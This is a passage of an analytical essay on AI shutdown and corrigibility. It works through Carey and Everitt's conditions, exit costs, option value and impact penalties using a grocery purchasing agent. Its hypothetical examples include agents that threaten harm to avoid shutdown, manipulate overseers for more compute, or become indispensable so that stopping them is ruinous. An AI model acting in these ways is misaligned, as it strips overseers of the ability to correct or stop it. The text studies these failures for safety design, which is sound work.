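Obedience and vigilance give the first inequality, and caution is the second. With invented numbers for the grocery chain, the three conditions work like this:

| The director's rule | Agent works well (70%) | Agent is faulty (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it run regardless | +40 | −60 | 10 |
| Stop it regardless | +5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Stop it when stopping is better | +40 | 0 | 28 |

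A director who stops the agent only when stopping is better expects 28. As in the proof, this is more than the 3.5 expected from always stopping it, which is more than 0.

### The indispensability loophole

Without caution, only the first inequality is left. It guarantees that the human does at least as well as they would by stopping the agent, which is a poor guarantee if stopping would be a disaster.

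Suppose the purchasing agent has replaced the stock software, signed its contracts and developed a costly fault. Never deploying the agent would have been worth 0, letting it run is now worth −100, and shutting it down is worth −300. A vigilant director compares −100 with −300 and does not ask for shutdown. The agent has told the director everything and would stop at once if asked, but the chain still ends up 100 worse off than if it had never deployed the agent.

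Carey and Everitt added the caution condition to close this loophole. The purchasing agent fails it because its shutdown is worth −300.

A stricter overseer would not help. Carey and Everitt at one point describe vigilance as requesting shutdown whenever the expected utility of letting the agent proceed is negative. Their formula instead compares continuing with stopping, and the two rules can give different answers unless stopping is worth exactly 0. A director who followed the verbal rule would stop the agent because continuing is worth −100, and would end up with −300. By the time the director faces this choice, both options are bad, so the remedy has to come earlier, while the agent is still taking on commitments.

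Carey and Everitt's definitions refer to the agent's behavior and its consequences, not its intentions. They see one advantage as being able to test whether an agent meets the definitions without looking inside it. Caution also applies to the grocery chain's agent whether it planned to become indispensable or gradually became so through sensible contracts. An agent that threatens to wreck the warehouse if anyone stops it violates caution too, because the threat makes stopping it worse.

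The requirement can still allow other kinds of manipulation if the agent does enough good to make up for them. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, an agent cures cancer but also manipulates the human into giving it more computing power. The human is better off on balance, so a vigilant human need not ask for shutdown.

In later work, caution has been easier to assume than to produce. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent, so an agent can accept correction and still leave people worse off, or benefit them while resisting correction. Nayebi then designs an agent with five strictly ranked goals, with deference to the human first and the task itself last. This agent provably benefits the human in a single round of a version of the off-switch game, but the proof assumes a vigilant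 human and caution "by design". The value of a shutdown in that game depends only on the state of the world before the agent acts. The agent has had no chance to make itself indispensable, so the game leaves out the case caution is meant to prevent.

Carey and Everitt make a similar assumption in one of their results. They show that utility indifference can produce a weaker form of shutdown instructability under several conditions, one of which is that shutdown would be at least neutral however the agent behaved.

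### Caution is an average

Carey and Everitt describe a cautious agent as one that "can always be shut down without disutility". Their formula is weaker because it averages over everything that might happen.

Suppose that in 90% of cases the chain could stop the purchasing agent and come out at +50, because a rival wholesaler is ready to step in. In the other 10% the wholesaler has gone out of business, and stopping is worth −300. The average is

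0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 300 = 45 − 30 = +15,

so the agent is cautious. Yet if the agent develops its fault in one of the bad cases, the director again has to choose between −100 and −300, and again keeps it running.

The theorem still holds. In the good cases the director gets at least 50, either by stopping the agent or by keeping it when that is better, and in the bad cases the director is stuck at −100. The expected utility is therefore at least 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = 35. But this figure is useful only to someone who does not yet know which case will come up. If a thousand chains used the same agent, about nine hundred could stop using it at a profit, while about a hundred would be stuck with it at a loss and get no help from the others' profits.

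Carey and Everitt say that *U* should already include any aversion to risk. This helps to some extent. If the director dreads bankruptcy enough to count the bad outcome as −600, the average falls to −15 and the agent fails. But if the chance of the bad outcome is only 5%, the average is +17.5 and the agent passes. However bad the outcome of a trap is, an agent that sets it can still pass a test based on the average if that outcome is rare enough.

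The obvious repair is to require caution in every situation the human might face:

E[*U*<sub>off</sub> | information] ≥ 0, whatever the information turns out to be.

The proof then works for each situation separately. Whenever the expected value of letting the agent run falls below 0, stopping is better, and a vigilant human stops it. No one has to keep a harmful agent running because halting it would be ruinous. Things may still turn out badly after a stop through ordinary bad luck, because the human knows only what to expect.

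Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, already read caution this way, paraphrasing it as the condition that shutting the agent down is never harmful. In their model, an agent is safe if it ends up in one of a set of "safe states", which it cannot leave. Whoever uses the model decides which states count. Gunter and colleagues suggest counting only harmless shutdowns, so a halt that left the grocery chain at −300 would not count as safe.

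Gunter and colleagues also ask whether an agent that is safe in testing stays safe when its surroundings change slightly. They prove that, for agents that pursue a known reward almost optimally, a small enough change raises the upper bound on the average time to reach a safe state by at most one step. The proof excludes agents that "play dead" by going to a state that closely resembles a safe one but isn't safe. The result is encouraging for anyone who tests before deployment that a halt is harmless, but a year of new contracts is not a small change. Their definition of safety also lets an agent resist shutdown for a while as long as it shuts down later.

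Requiring caution in every situation would rule out many actions. The purchasing agent could not cancel one dairy supplier before the next had started delivering, because a halt in between would leave the shops without milk. It also could not retire the old stock software until the staff had something else to use. A careful manager might take these precautions anyway, at some expense.

Other consequences are harder to defend. If a fire destroys the chain's reserve warehouse, stopping the agent may suddenly become ruinous, although the agent had nothing to do with the fire. The strict condition would have barred the agent from the start, because a fire was always possible. No amount of backup would satisfy the condition, because the backup could be destroyed too. It would be more practical to limit how likely a ruinous halt may be and how large the loss may get. This would allow some of the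 risk that the strict condition removes, but somebody would at least have to state how much.

### Whether people could change their minds

A natural test of human control is to ask what would happen if the human wanted something else. The AI researcher Alexander Turner called this *non-obstruction* in 2020 and suggested that it is an underlying reason for wanting corrigible agents. In Turner's original version, switching an AI on should leave a person at least as able to achieve any goal in some broad range as leaving it off would.

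Carey and Everitt turn this into a condition on their shutdown problem. Take a list of ways in which the human's preferences might change, each with the change in behaviour that would go with it. An agent is non-obstructive if, after every change on the list,

E[*U*] ≥ E[*U*<sub>off</sub>].

They count only changes that *preserve vigilance*, meaning that a human who was vigilant before the change is still vigilant after it. Without this restriction, an agent could fail the test because a director lost interest in the business and stopped reading its reports.

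Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under all such changes. One direction follows from the earlier proof. The human remains vigilant and the agent still obeys, so the human does at least as well as by stopping. For the other direction, if an agent would disobey in even one rare situation, then under some possible set of preferences that disobedience would be bad enough that shutting the agent down would have been better. The same is true of a single lapse in vigilance, which is why they require both conditions to hold with certainty.

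The theorem gives a reason to prefer agents that follow instructions over agents that work out for themselves when to stop. One version of Carey and Everitt's chatbot manipulates the person and then does the opposite of what they ask. It knows the person well enough to shut down whenever it should. But if the person came to care only about being obeyed, keeping this chatbot would be worth −1 and shutting it down would be worth 0.

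As Carey and Everitt point out, none of this excludes an indispensable agent. The faulty purchasing agent passes because running it is worth −100 and stopping it is worth −300. If the director then decides that buying from local farms matters more than low prices, and the agent's contracts make that impossible, the value of running it might fall to −250. Stopping it is still worth −300, so the agent passes again. Even at −100, it would fail Turner's original comparison with never having switched it on, which is worth 0.

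### No worse off than what, and who decides

Caution depends on where the neutral level is. Carey and Everitt note that they lose no generality by putting it at 0, because anyone can shift a utility scale so that 0 marks whatever level they require. This is mathematically true, but moving the zero also changes which agents pass. If the grocery chain's owners decide that anything above −350 on the old scale is acceptable, a halt is worth +50 and the purchasing agent counts as cautious, even though it has not cancelled any contracts. Owners who already depend on an agent have a motive to lower the standard in this way, so they would do better to settle on it before deployment.

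The result also depends on when counting starts. Suppose the agent saved the chain 400 before it developed its fault. Counted from the first day, stopping it now is worth 400 − 300 = +100, and letting it run is worth 400 − 100 = +300. The director keeps the faulty agent, yet it satisfies caution because the early savings cover the loss from stopping. Counted from today, the values are −300 and −100, and the agent fails. The definition allows either starting point. Counting from the first day is reasonable for judging whether the whole project was worthwhile, but counting from today makes more sense for finding out whether the director can still afford to stop.

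The utility *U* in the model belongs to a single human, so a halt might leave the director comfortably above zero while a dozen farms lose their only buyer. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that users may make harmful requests, and say that designers must then add constraints that reduce the user's control. They suggest that control by some democratic process might be better, though it could also produce inappropriate requests.

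A more fundamental objection is that caution and vigilance both refer to the human's true utility function, which nobody knows how to write down. If designers had it, they could build an agent that maximised it, and would need an off switch much less. Nayebi objects that Carey and Everitt's approach assumes access to an explicit baseline of human utility, which limits its practical use.

Carey and Everitt raise this difficulty themselves and give a partial answer. They propose an algorithm that maximises an ordinary reward subject to the three conditions, but accept that applying it directly would require the human's utility function. They see the definitions mainly as a target for methods that need less knowledge. For example, AI advisers could promote vigilance by debating a plan's merits in front of the human, and designers could approximate caution by penalising actions with large or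 irreversible effects. Carey and Everitt expect some existing methods to fall short, and leave it to future work to determine which come close enough to be safe in practice.

The objection seems weaker against caution than against vigilance. Vigilance requires the director to judge correctly, in every situation, whether continuing is better than stopping, even though the difference may be small, whereas caution requires knowing only that a halt would leave things acceptable. A director who cannot say what a discount on cheese is worth can still list what the shops need on the morning after a halt: food on the shelves, wages paid and a stock record that the staff can read. The list will be incomplete, but writing it takes far less than a full account of what the director values.

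### Agents that nobody can simply switch off

An AI system that runs a power grid seems to be a clear counterexample to this requirement. Shutting it off on a winter evening could black out a country, so a strict reading would ban it, no matter how well it worked or how readily it obeyed.

Carey and Everitt use the example of an electricity network to show why "just pull the plug" does not adequately define shutdown for advanced systems. Ideally, they write, the agent should cease its influence on the world and "responsibly return control back to the user". On this view, shutting down an agent that runs the grid leaves human operators running it. *U*<sub>off</sub> is then the value of a grid under human control, and no longer includes the harm from the blackout.

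This works well for a grid that still has a staffed control room. Suppose never deploying the system is worth 0, an abrupt halt is worth −1,000, and a handover to trained operators is worth −5 because of some overtime and a few less efficient hours. Even the handover fails a strict test at zero, so the neutral level has to be low enough to allow for the ordinary losses of changing over. With that allowance, the system would pass the caution test as long as the operators were there. If the company dismissed them, the same system would fail, because nobody could take back control.

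Redefining shutdown also changes what it means to obey. A halt can take a second, but a handover may take hours, and the agent keeps running the grid during that time despite the order to stop. Operators who are replacing an outdated system can wait. If they think the agent is sabotaging the network, they want it off immediately, and the result is again −1,000. An agent can therefore be cautious about handovers but not about abrupt halts, so an overseer needs to know the figure for each. Carey and Everitt say that what shutdown means has received only limited attention.

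Keeping a control room staffed for a shutdown that may never happen is expensive. Thorstad uses the term "safety tax" for performance that designers give up to make a system safer, and argues that whether shutdown safeguards justify such a tax depends on how prone agents are to resist. That is a fair way to judge a method that makes agents obey, but a poor guide to how much to spend on precautions, because the operators of a perfectly obedient grid system would need the control room just as much.

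## Working out when stopping costs more than it saves

How much to spend on a grid's control room depends on how much damage a halt would do without one and how likely the operators are to need a halt. The same two factors matter in deciding when to stop an agent. Even with simple machinery, people can err by stopping it or by failing to stop it. Perez describes an escalator near Boston where, in February 2026, riders passed a trapped man for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button. He died ten days later. But the button stops the escalator at once, so pressing it needlessly can injure riders. An overseer has to weigh the two errors, and an agent's commitments make a mistaken stop more damaging.

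### The stopping threshold

The grocery chain's director now has a more serious worry than wasted produce. The purchasing agent may have learned to favour suppliers that skip their hygiene checks, because those suppliers charge less. The probability of this fault is *p*. If the agent has the fault, running it for another year will cost *H* in food poisoning, lawsuits and lost custom. If it doesn't, another year will save *B* compared with the chain's old way of buying. Stopping the agent costs *K*, the exit cost, in either case. *K* covers the losses during the switch back to the old way of buying, so it does not overlap with *B*.

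Continuing is worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pH* in expectation, and stopping is worth −*K*. The director should stop the agent when

−*K* > (1 − *p*)*B* − *pH*,

which rearranges to

*p* > (*B* + *K*) / (*H* + *B*).

The right-hand side is the *stopping threshold*, the probability of harm above which stopping is better. The table uses invented figures, in thousands of dollars, with *B* = 50 and *H* = 1,000. The last column shows how strong the evidence must be to reach the threshold for a director who starts out thinking there is a 2% chance that the agent is faulty. Strength is how many times more likely the evidence is if the agent is faulty than if it is sound.

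| Exit cost *K* | Stopping threshold | Strength of evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 2.5 |
| 200 | 24% | 15 |
| 500 | 52% | 54 |
| 950 | 95% | 980 |
| 1,000 | 100% | No evidence is enough |

Suppose an inspector finds a filthy warehouse at one of the agent's new suppliers, which is ten times as likely if the agent has the fault. The director's estimate of the chance that the agent has the fault rises from 2% to 17%. That is ample reason to stop an agent with no exit cost, but not enough to stop one with an exit cost of 200.

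At that exit cost, a director who thinks a fault is 20% likely expects to lose 160 by keeping the agent and 200 by stopping it, so the agent is indispensable. Once the exit cost *K* reaches *H*, the loss from a fault, the director has no reason to stop the agent even with proof of the fault.

A more useful agent also has a higher threshold. With no exit cost, doubling *B* to 100 raises the threshold from 5% to 9%, which is reasonable because the chain has more to lose by stopping a sound agent. An exit cost raises the threshold in the same way, but in return the chain gets only what the commitments saved.

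Perez argues that the law has to settle what evidence justifies stopping an AI system. The formula suggests that no single percentage will be right for every company. A regulator's rule that every company must stop at 10% suspicion would be right for this chain only if its exit cost were 55.

Formal models of oversight often leave *K* out. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models an AI that chooses between acting and asking, and a human who chooses between trusting it and stepping in. In one version, the human can step in only by shutting the system down, and the cost of oversight is the mental effort of being asked. For the grocery chain, that effort would be a tiny part of the total cost of a shutdown.

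### A ledger of exit costs

The director has to calculate *K* by adding up individual commitments, and the total depends on the date. A useful ledger would record when each commitment began, when it lapses, what stopping today would cost and who would pay. Here is a summary for an agent the chain deployed in January.

| | March | September | Following March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees for ending supply contracts early | 80 | 180 | 300 |
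| Unsaleable goods arriving under standing orders | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Rebuilding the stock record | 30 | 110 | 230 |
| Hiring and training buyers | 50 | 130 | 240 |
| Taking over suppliers' queries and invoices | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| **Exit cost *K*** | **200** | **500** | **950** |
| **Stopping threshold** | **24%** | **52%** | **95%** |
| **Director's estimate of *p*** | **5%** | **30%** | **80%** |

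Contract fees are the easiest entry to fill in, because the contracts state them. The entry for the stock record is harder. In March, the old software is still on a server and several people remember how to use it. A year later, its data are useless and some of those people have left, but no document records these changes.

*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) lists things that can make it expensive to leave a provider of software-writing agents, including proprietary interfaces, the provider's ways of structuring data and context, work processes adapted to the system, skills staff have acquired, and complementary tools. Most of these apply to purchasing too. A company may also come to depend on one provider's models to produce its software. If the chain were in that position, it might need the agent's own supplier to build the replacement.

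The calculation should also include the loss of the agent's memory. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that consumers who leave an AI lose its tailored memory and have to teach their preferences to another. The purchasing agent may know which dairy always delivers late, and a new buyer would have to find out.

The ledger leaves out *sunk costs*, the money already spent, so a director who keeps the agent "because we paid 400 to install it" is making a mistake. A *switching cost* is what a customer must pay or lose to change suppliers. If the chain would need to replace its agent with a rival's that costs 400 to install, that 400 belongs in *K* because it has not been spent yet.

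A contract can include both sunk costs and exit costs. A non-refundable deposit is sunk once the chain has paid it, while a cancellation fee is an exit cost until the contract ends. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, describes most investment spending as largely sunk because a firm cannot disinvest. If the firm can recover some of the money by stopping, for example by selling back an unused licence for 60, *K* falls by that amount.

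### Evidence that arrives after the commitments

In the ledger, the director's suspicion rises from 5% to 80% but never reaches the threshold. If the exit cost had stayed at 200, the director would have stopped the agent in September, when suspicion was at 30%.

This is a small case of the *Collingridge dilemma*, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can control it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, Collingridge wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

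Collingridge used the term *control cost* for the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision, which is close to *K*. He also used the word *corrigibility*, long before AI researchers did, for how easily people can correct a decision about technology. AI researchers use the word to describe the agent's disposition, but in Collingridge's sense the purchasing agent becomes less corrigible with every contract, even if it follows every order.

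He advised preferring choices that are easy to correct, since nobody can foresee which ones will need correcting. He favoured many small units over a few large ones, and criticised nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle for their long lead times, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning, in which planners build extra supply in case demand grows, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and the resulting growth seems to prove the planners right. A purchasing agent could do the same by over-ordering cheese and then discounting it until it sold.

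*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, reviews about forty years of risk management and finds that the dilemma between knowledge and control is real but often manageable. Regulators have reduced many kinds of pollution because new technologies often do harm through familiar materials and energy flows. Aviation and nuclear power have built layers of precaution into their equipment and routines. According to the article, however, letting control lag behind and then catch up works only where the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible.

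This helps the grocery chain in one respect. The director may be unable to foresee the hygiene fault, but cancellation fees and lost skills are old problems that a competent manager can estimate before signing anything. However, the article lists diffuse, expansive and poorly defined capabilities among the hardest risks to manage, and a general-purpose agent has many of those.

### Refusing a bad contract in advance

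A director who expects to learn about faults later can take this into account when signing. Suppose there is a chance *q* that the agent is harmful and that somebody discovers this before the harm occurs. The director will then take the cheaper way out, which is to stop the agent and lose *K* or to keep it and lose *H*. Without any commitments, the director could stop it for nothing. So the commitments add an expected burden of

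*q* × min(*K*, *H*),

where min means the smaller of the two. If *q* is 10%, an exit cost of 200 adds a burden of 20, and an exit cost of 950 adds 95. If a first contract would add 200 to the exit cost, the director should sign it if it saves 30 and refuse it if it saves 15.

Environmental economists worked out the general principle in 1974. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and separately Claude Henry, asked what is lost when someone makes an irreversible choice before learning more. Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the problem for a tract of land that people can preserve or develop in each of two periods. Land developed in the first period stays developed in the second. The second period's benefits are uncertain until it begins, when everyone learns them.

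Say that developed land will be worth 10 in the second period, and preserved land will be worth 0 or 16 with equal probability. A planner who works only with averages compares 10 with 8 and sees no reason to hold back. But a planner who leaves the land alone can choose after learning the answer, and so gets 10 half the time and 16 the other half, an average of 13. The difference of 3 is the *option value* of not developing yet:

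option value = E[max(developed, preserved)] − max(E[developed], E[preserved]).

Developing at once is worthwhile only if it gains more than 3 in the first period. In general, the option value is never negative, because someone who learns the facts before choosing does at least as well on average as someone who has to choose first. Fisher notes that this does not depend on risk aversion.

Fisher also stresses that postponing the decision has value only because the decision-maker expects to learn something by waiting, and the OECD makes the same point in its account of cost-benefit analysis. If the grocery chain never inspects its suppliers, *q* is close to zero and every contract looks free of burden. The arithmetic is correct, since there is little point in paying for an exit if the chain will never find a reason to use it. But a faulty agent would then keep running and cost the full 1,000.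 Inspections and cheap exits are each worth more when the chain has the other.

Irreversibility should usually make people more careful. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that this rule holds more widely than economists had recognised, but can fail when people are very reluctant to let their consumption vary over time.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies this reasoning to companies adopting AI while the technology improves quickly. A company that deploys now spends money it can't recover, and the system it installs may benefit from only part of later progress. If it waits, it keeps its options but learns nothing about using AI in its own business. A pilot costs some money, but it teaches the company how to use the technology and leaves the larger decision open.

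The paper warns that a sequence of decisions is not always a real option. To have one, the company needs a credible right to choose later, a limit on its losses and a meaningful decision still to make. A two-store trial of the purchasing agent would meet these conditions if both stores kept their old stock software. If the trial involved signing three-year contracts for all the stores, the company would already have made the main decision.

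### How a careful director can still get stuck

Some directors would knowingly accept an enormous exit cost. If *q* is only 2%, the burden can never exceed 20, so a set of contracts that saves 60 is worth signing even if it makes the agent impossible to stop at an acceptable cost. This is true even though the director will regret signing in one case out of fifty.

The director can end up with contracts that were bad bets only if the calculation leaves something out, such as harm to other people. Suppose a hygiene fault costs 1,000, of which the chain bears only 300 and shoppers who become ill bear the rest. A director who counts only the chain's losses has a threshold of (50 + *K*)/350, which is 71% at an exit cost of 200 and 100% at 300. Above 300, the director will not stop the agent on any evidence. If the director counted everyone's losses, the threshold at an exit cost of 300 would be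 33%.

The same omission distorts the earlier decision to sign. Suppose *q* is 10% and a set of contracts saves 40 but adds 1,000 to the exit cost. The full burden is 100, but the director never sees more than 30 of it, so signing looks worthwhile.

Exit costs can also fall on outsiders, such as farms that would lose their only buyer. A director who ignores those costs will stop the agent too readily. Whether this error is larger than the opposite one varies from case to case, but a company's interest alone is a poor guide to when it should stop the agent.

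Exit costs can also go uncounted because they build up in small amounts. Suppose an agent makes a hundred minor commitments, each saving 0.8 and adding 10 to the exit cost. At a *q* of 10%, each commitment adds a burden of 1, so it is a slightly bad deal, but an agent that looks only at prices will accept all of them. Together they save 80, add a burden of 100, and raise the exit cost by 1,000, though no single decision was large enough to discuss.

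People can accumulate small commitments too, but agents may do it faster. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) defines *deployment friction* as the cost of carrying out a decision reliably divided by the cost of generating it. In its model, halving this friction doubles the growth in decisions that a given capability budget supports. This relation is theoretical rather than measured, but it fits a purchasing agent that can sign contracts faster than a human buyer can.

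A subtler mistake is to estimate the exit cost of each commitment separately when undoing them together would cost more than the sum. Retiring the old stock software might add only 50 to the exit cost while experienced buyers still know what is on the shelves, and letting the buyers go might add only 50 while the old software still works. Doing both could add 400, because nobody would then know what the stores had.

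If each step saves 10 and adds a burden of 5 on its own, each looks worthwhile. Together they save 20 and add a burden of 40. A director who had already retired the software and correctly priced the loss of the buyers would see that losing them raises the exit cost by another 350, and would keep them. If different managers approve the two steps without talking to each other, the chain gets stuck with the higher exit cost.

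The problem gets worse once *K* exceeds *H*, because a discovered fault will then cost the chain 1,000 whatever else it signs. Further contracts don't raise that cost, so the director no longer has this reason to refuse them. Undoing a few contracts won't lower the cost either, unless doing so brings the exit cost back below 1,000.

The company that sells the agent may benefit when it is costly to stop. Farrell and Klemperer, in *Co-ordination and Lock-in*, explain that switching costs give sellers lucrative power over existing customers. Sellers compete for that power in advance with introductory offers and price wars, which can be an adequate substitute for ordinary competition. So a chain that receives a generous first-year discount may be fairly paid for getting locked in. But the shoppers who might eat the unsafe food get no share of the discount unless prices fall.

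### Waiting before giving up

The threshold so far treats stopping as a now-or-never decision, but overseers can often wait for more evidence. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, observed that firms stay in business for long periods despite operating losses, and explained this by comparing real investments to financial options. A firm that leaves gives up the chance to be in the market if conditions improve, and might have to pay the cost of entry again to return. Past spending is still irrelevant, since the firm is trying to avoid a future cost.

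Suppose laboratory tests will show in a month whether the purchasing agent has the hygiene fault. The director estimates a 30% chance that it does. The exit cost is 200 and will not change, and the agent will not be restarted if it is stopped.

- Stopping today costs 200.
- Running the agent for the whole year regardless has an expected cost of 265.
- Running it for a month and stopping it if the tests show a fault has an expected cost of 50.

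Waiting is by far the best choice, even though 30% is above the ordinary threshold of 24%. By the same calculation, the director should stop immediately only if the fault is more than 75% likely.

If the director can instead suspend and restart the agent for free, the sensible policy is to suspend it whenever the fault is more than 5% likely, test the food, and restart it if the results are good. The director then does not have to sell suspect food while waiting for the laboratory. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* similarly finds that uncertainty does not affect when a firm invests if it can reverse the investment.

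The case for waiting also depends on when the harm comes. The figures above are based on harm spread evenly over the year. If most of the poisoning would happen in the first week, the test results would arrive too late to be much use. If *K* rises during the month, the director may have better evidence but be further from the threshold.

Uncertainty isn't always a reason to continue. Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, analyses research projects with unpredictable outcomes and finds that a firm may abandon them quickly as profitability declines, sometimes while it still expects a profit. Dixit's analysis of firms therefore doesn't show that every overseer should keep an agent running.

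### Whether declining to stop is a failure

A director who refuses an expensive stop may be doing the job well. Suppose the fault is 40% likely and the exit cost is 500. Keeping the agent has an expected cost of 370, so forcing the director to stop it would raise the expected cost by 130. If the chain also priced its commitments properly when it made them, no one did anything wrong.

Economists have made a similar objection to loose claims about lock-in. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three ways early choices can shape later outcomes, and argue that only the third implies a market error. In the first, the starting point matters but leaves nobody worse off. In the second, people regret a choice that is expensive to reverse, but they could not have chosen better with what they knew. In the third, people could have avoided or corrected a bad outcome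 and did not.

The objection seems right about the director on the day of the decision. But it does not excuse a chain that ignored its shoppers' losses or let an agent sign a hundred small contracts that nobody added up. Somebody made those avoidable errors months before the director had to choose. Anyone who accepts the objection should care more about how contracts are signed, because it implies that a braver director could not have fixed the problem later.

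An exit cost also makes the decision not to stop an agent less informative. In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a rational human who leaves the robot running shows that its action is good. With an exit cost of *K*, leaving it running shows only that the action is better than losing *K*. The same applies to outside observers, such as the chain's owners. If the chain can stop the agent at no cost and has not, they can infer that the director thinks a fault is less than 5% likely. At an exit cost of 950, they can infer only that the director thinks a fault is less than 95% likely.

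Vendors respond to exit costs too. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) presents a model in which switching costs limit what a customer can do after monitoring finds a problem, so the vendor faces less market pressure to fix it. In the ledger's last column, the vendor's customer will tolerate an 80% chance of unsafe food. Each month the director may be right not to stop the agent, and the vendor may be right, commercially, not to repair it. This is the best reply to the objection, because once the chain has taken on the exit cost, that cost causes harm even when everyone reasons well.

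### When the exit cost falls

Exit costs can fall as well as rise. A contract with one month left usually costs less to end than one with a year left, so the director can use the expiry dates in the ledger to see when stopping will be cheaper.

When it is cheap to stop the agent depends on how those renewal dates are spaced. Suppose the chain has four one-year contracts, each with a cancellation fee of 10 for every month remaining. If they all renew on the same day, the total fee starts at 480 and falls to zero just before the next renewal, so the director has one day a year to stop the agent without a fee. If they renew three months apart, the total stays between 180 and 300. The average is 240 either way. Renewing together makes the agent easier to stop, but the chain then has to look for four suppliers at once.

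Some reductions cost money. Suppose the director faces the ledger's last column, with an exit cost of 950 and an 80% chance of a fault. Over the next six months the chain could let contracts lapse, cancel standing orders with proper notice, rebuild the stock record and train some buyers. If this preparation cost 120 and brought the exit cost down to 200, the choices over the coming year would be:

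| The director's plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Stop today | 950 |
| Keep the agent all year | 790 |
| Prepare for six months, then stop | 715 |

The threshold calculation compares only stopping the agent today with letting it continue, so it leaves out the least costly plan, which is to prepare first and stop the agent later. Having a successor ready to take over would further reduce the cost of stopping, as would being able to move the agent's records elsewhere. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* argues that rights to move data and common technical standards would weaken the lock-in created by an AI's accumulated memory.

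But preparing for six months would probably mean selling unsafe food for six months. The director would do better to stop only the part of the agent's work that is causing concern, which is possible only if the chain has kept the parts separate. In June 2026, as Perez recounts, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access did not return until July 1.

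For the grocery chain, suppose chilled goods account for 900 of the possible harm, 20 of the yearly saving and 120 of the exit cost. If the director can stop only the agent's buying of chilled goods, the threshold for doing so is (20 + 120)/(900 + 20), or about 15%, compared with 95% for stopping the whole agent.

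## Penalising the agent for closing off options

The purchasing agent accepted a hundred slightly bad contracts because it considered only prices. Designers could add an *impact measure*, which lowers the agent's reward when it changes the world, or what can still be achieved in it, more than its task requires. If the agent lost reward each time it made a commitment, the exit cost might grow more slowly without the director having to review every contract.

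### Low impact

*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes the aim as getting an AI to carry out its task and "do nothing else". Yudkowsky's example of an AI painting a car shows why this is appealing. Nobody could list everything the AI should leave alone, but "change as little as possible" might be simple enough to define.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave the idea a general form:

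*U* = *u* − *μR*.

Here *u* rewards the task, *R* measures impact, and *μ* sets how heavily impact counts. The reward *u* has an upper limit, so success at the task can never outweigh the penalty for an enormous impact.

To calculate *R*, they compare the world in which somebody switches the AI on, *X*, with the world in which nobody does, ¬*X*. They describe each world by millions or billions of assorted facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One of their measures is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of these facts, *V*<sub>w</sub>:

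*R* = max<sub>w</sub> |P(*V*<sub>w</sub> | *X*) − P(*V*<sub>w</sub> | ¬*X*)|.

Suppose the only fact on the list were whether a local dairy survives the year. If its chance of surviving were 70% without the purchasing agent and 40% with it, *R* would be 0.3. The list is long because an AI could hardly gain great power without affecting something on it.

This measure counts every kind of change, including the cheaper milk that the chain wanted. Later measures count changes in what the agent could still do. They come closer to measuring the exit cost, because a contract does most of its harm by ruling out other arrangements.

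### Counting lost options

Three such measures appeared between 2018 and 2020. Their inventors tested them on small learning agents in gridworlds, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but they clearly show which incentives each design creates.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from how easily the agent can get from one state of the world to another. The reachability of state *y* from state *x* is

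*R*(*x*; *y*) = max E[*γ*<sup>*N*</sup>],

where *N* is the number of steps the journey takes, the maximum is over everything the agent might do, and *γ* is a number up to 1. If *γ* is below 1, distant states count for less. A state that the agent can never reach counts as 0. *Relative reachability* is then the average loss of reachability over all states:

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) Σ<sub>x</sub> max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0).

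*s* is the current state, |*S*| is the number of states, and *s*′ is the *baseline*, the state that the measure compares with the result of the agent's actions.

In their Box gridworld, a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent can push it down into a corner, where it stays permanently, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right. Neither push lets the agent get back to exactly where it started. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, is therefore at its maximum for both, and the agent takes the short route. Relative reachability gives the push into the corner a larger penalty. If 20 states were reachable before, 18 after the push to the right and 8 after the push into the corner, the penalties with *γ* = 1 would be 0.1 and 0.6. Krakovna and colleagues trained each agent for 10,000 rounds and scored it from 0 for the unsafe route to 1 for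 the safe one. Agents with no penalty or the simpler penalty scored 0, and agents with relative reachability scored close to 1.

This measure can miss exit costs because, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, it counts the time needed to reach a state but not the price. If the chain can leave a contract tomorrow by paying 300, leaving is one step away, so the measure rates the contract as almost harmless.

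Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of extra goals besides its task and penalises it for changing how well it could pursue them:

Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ<sub>i</sub> |*Q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*, *a*) − *Q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*, ∅)|.

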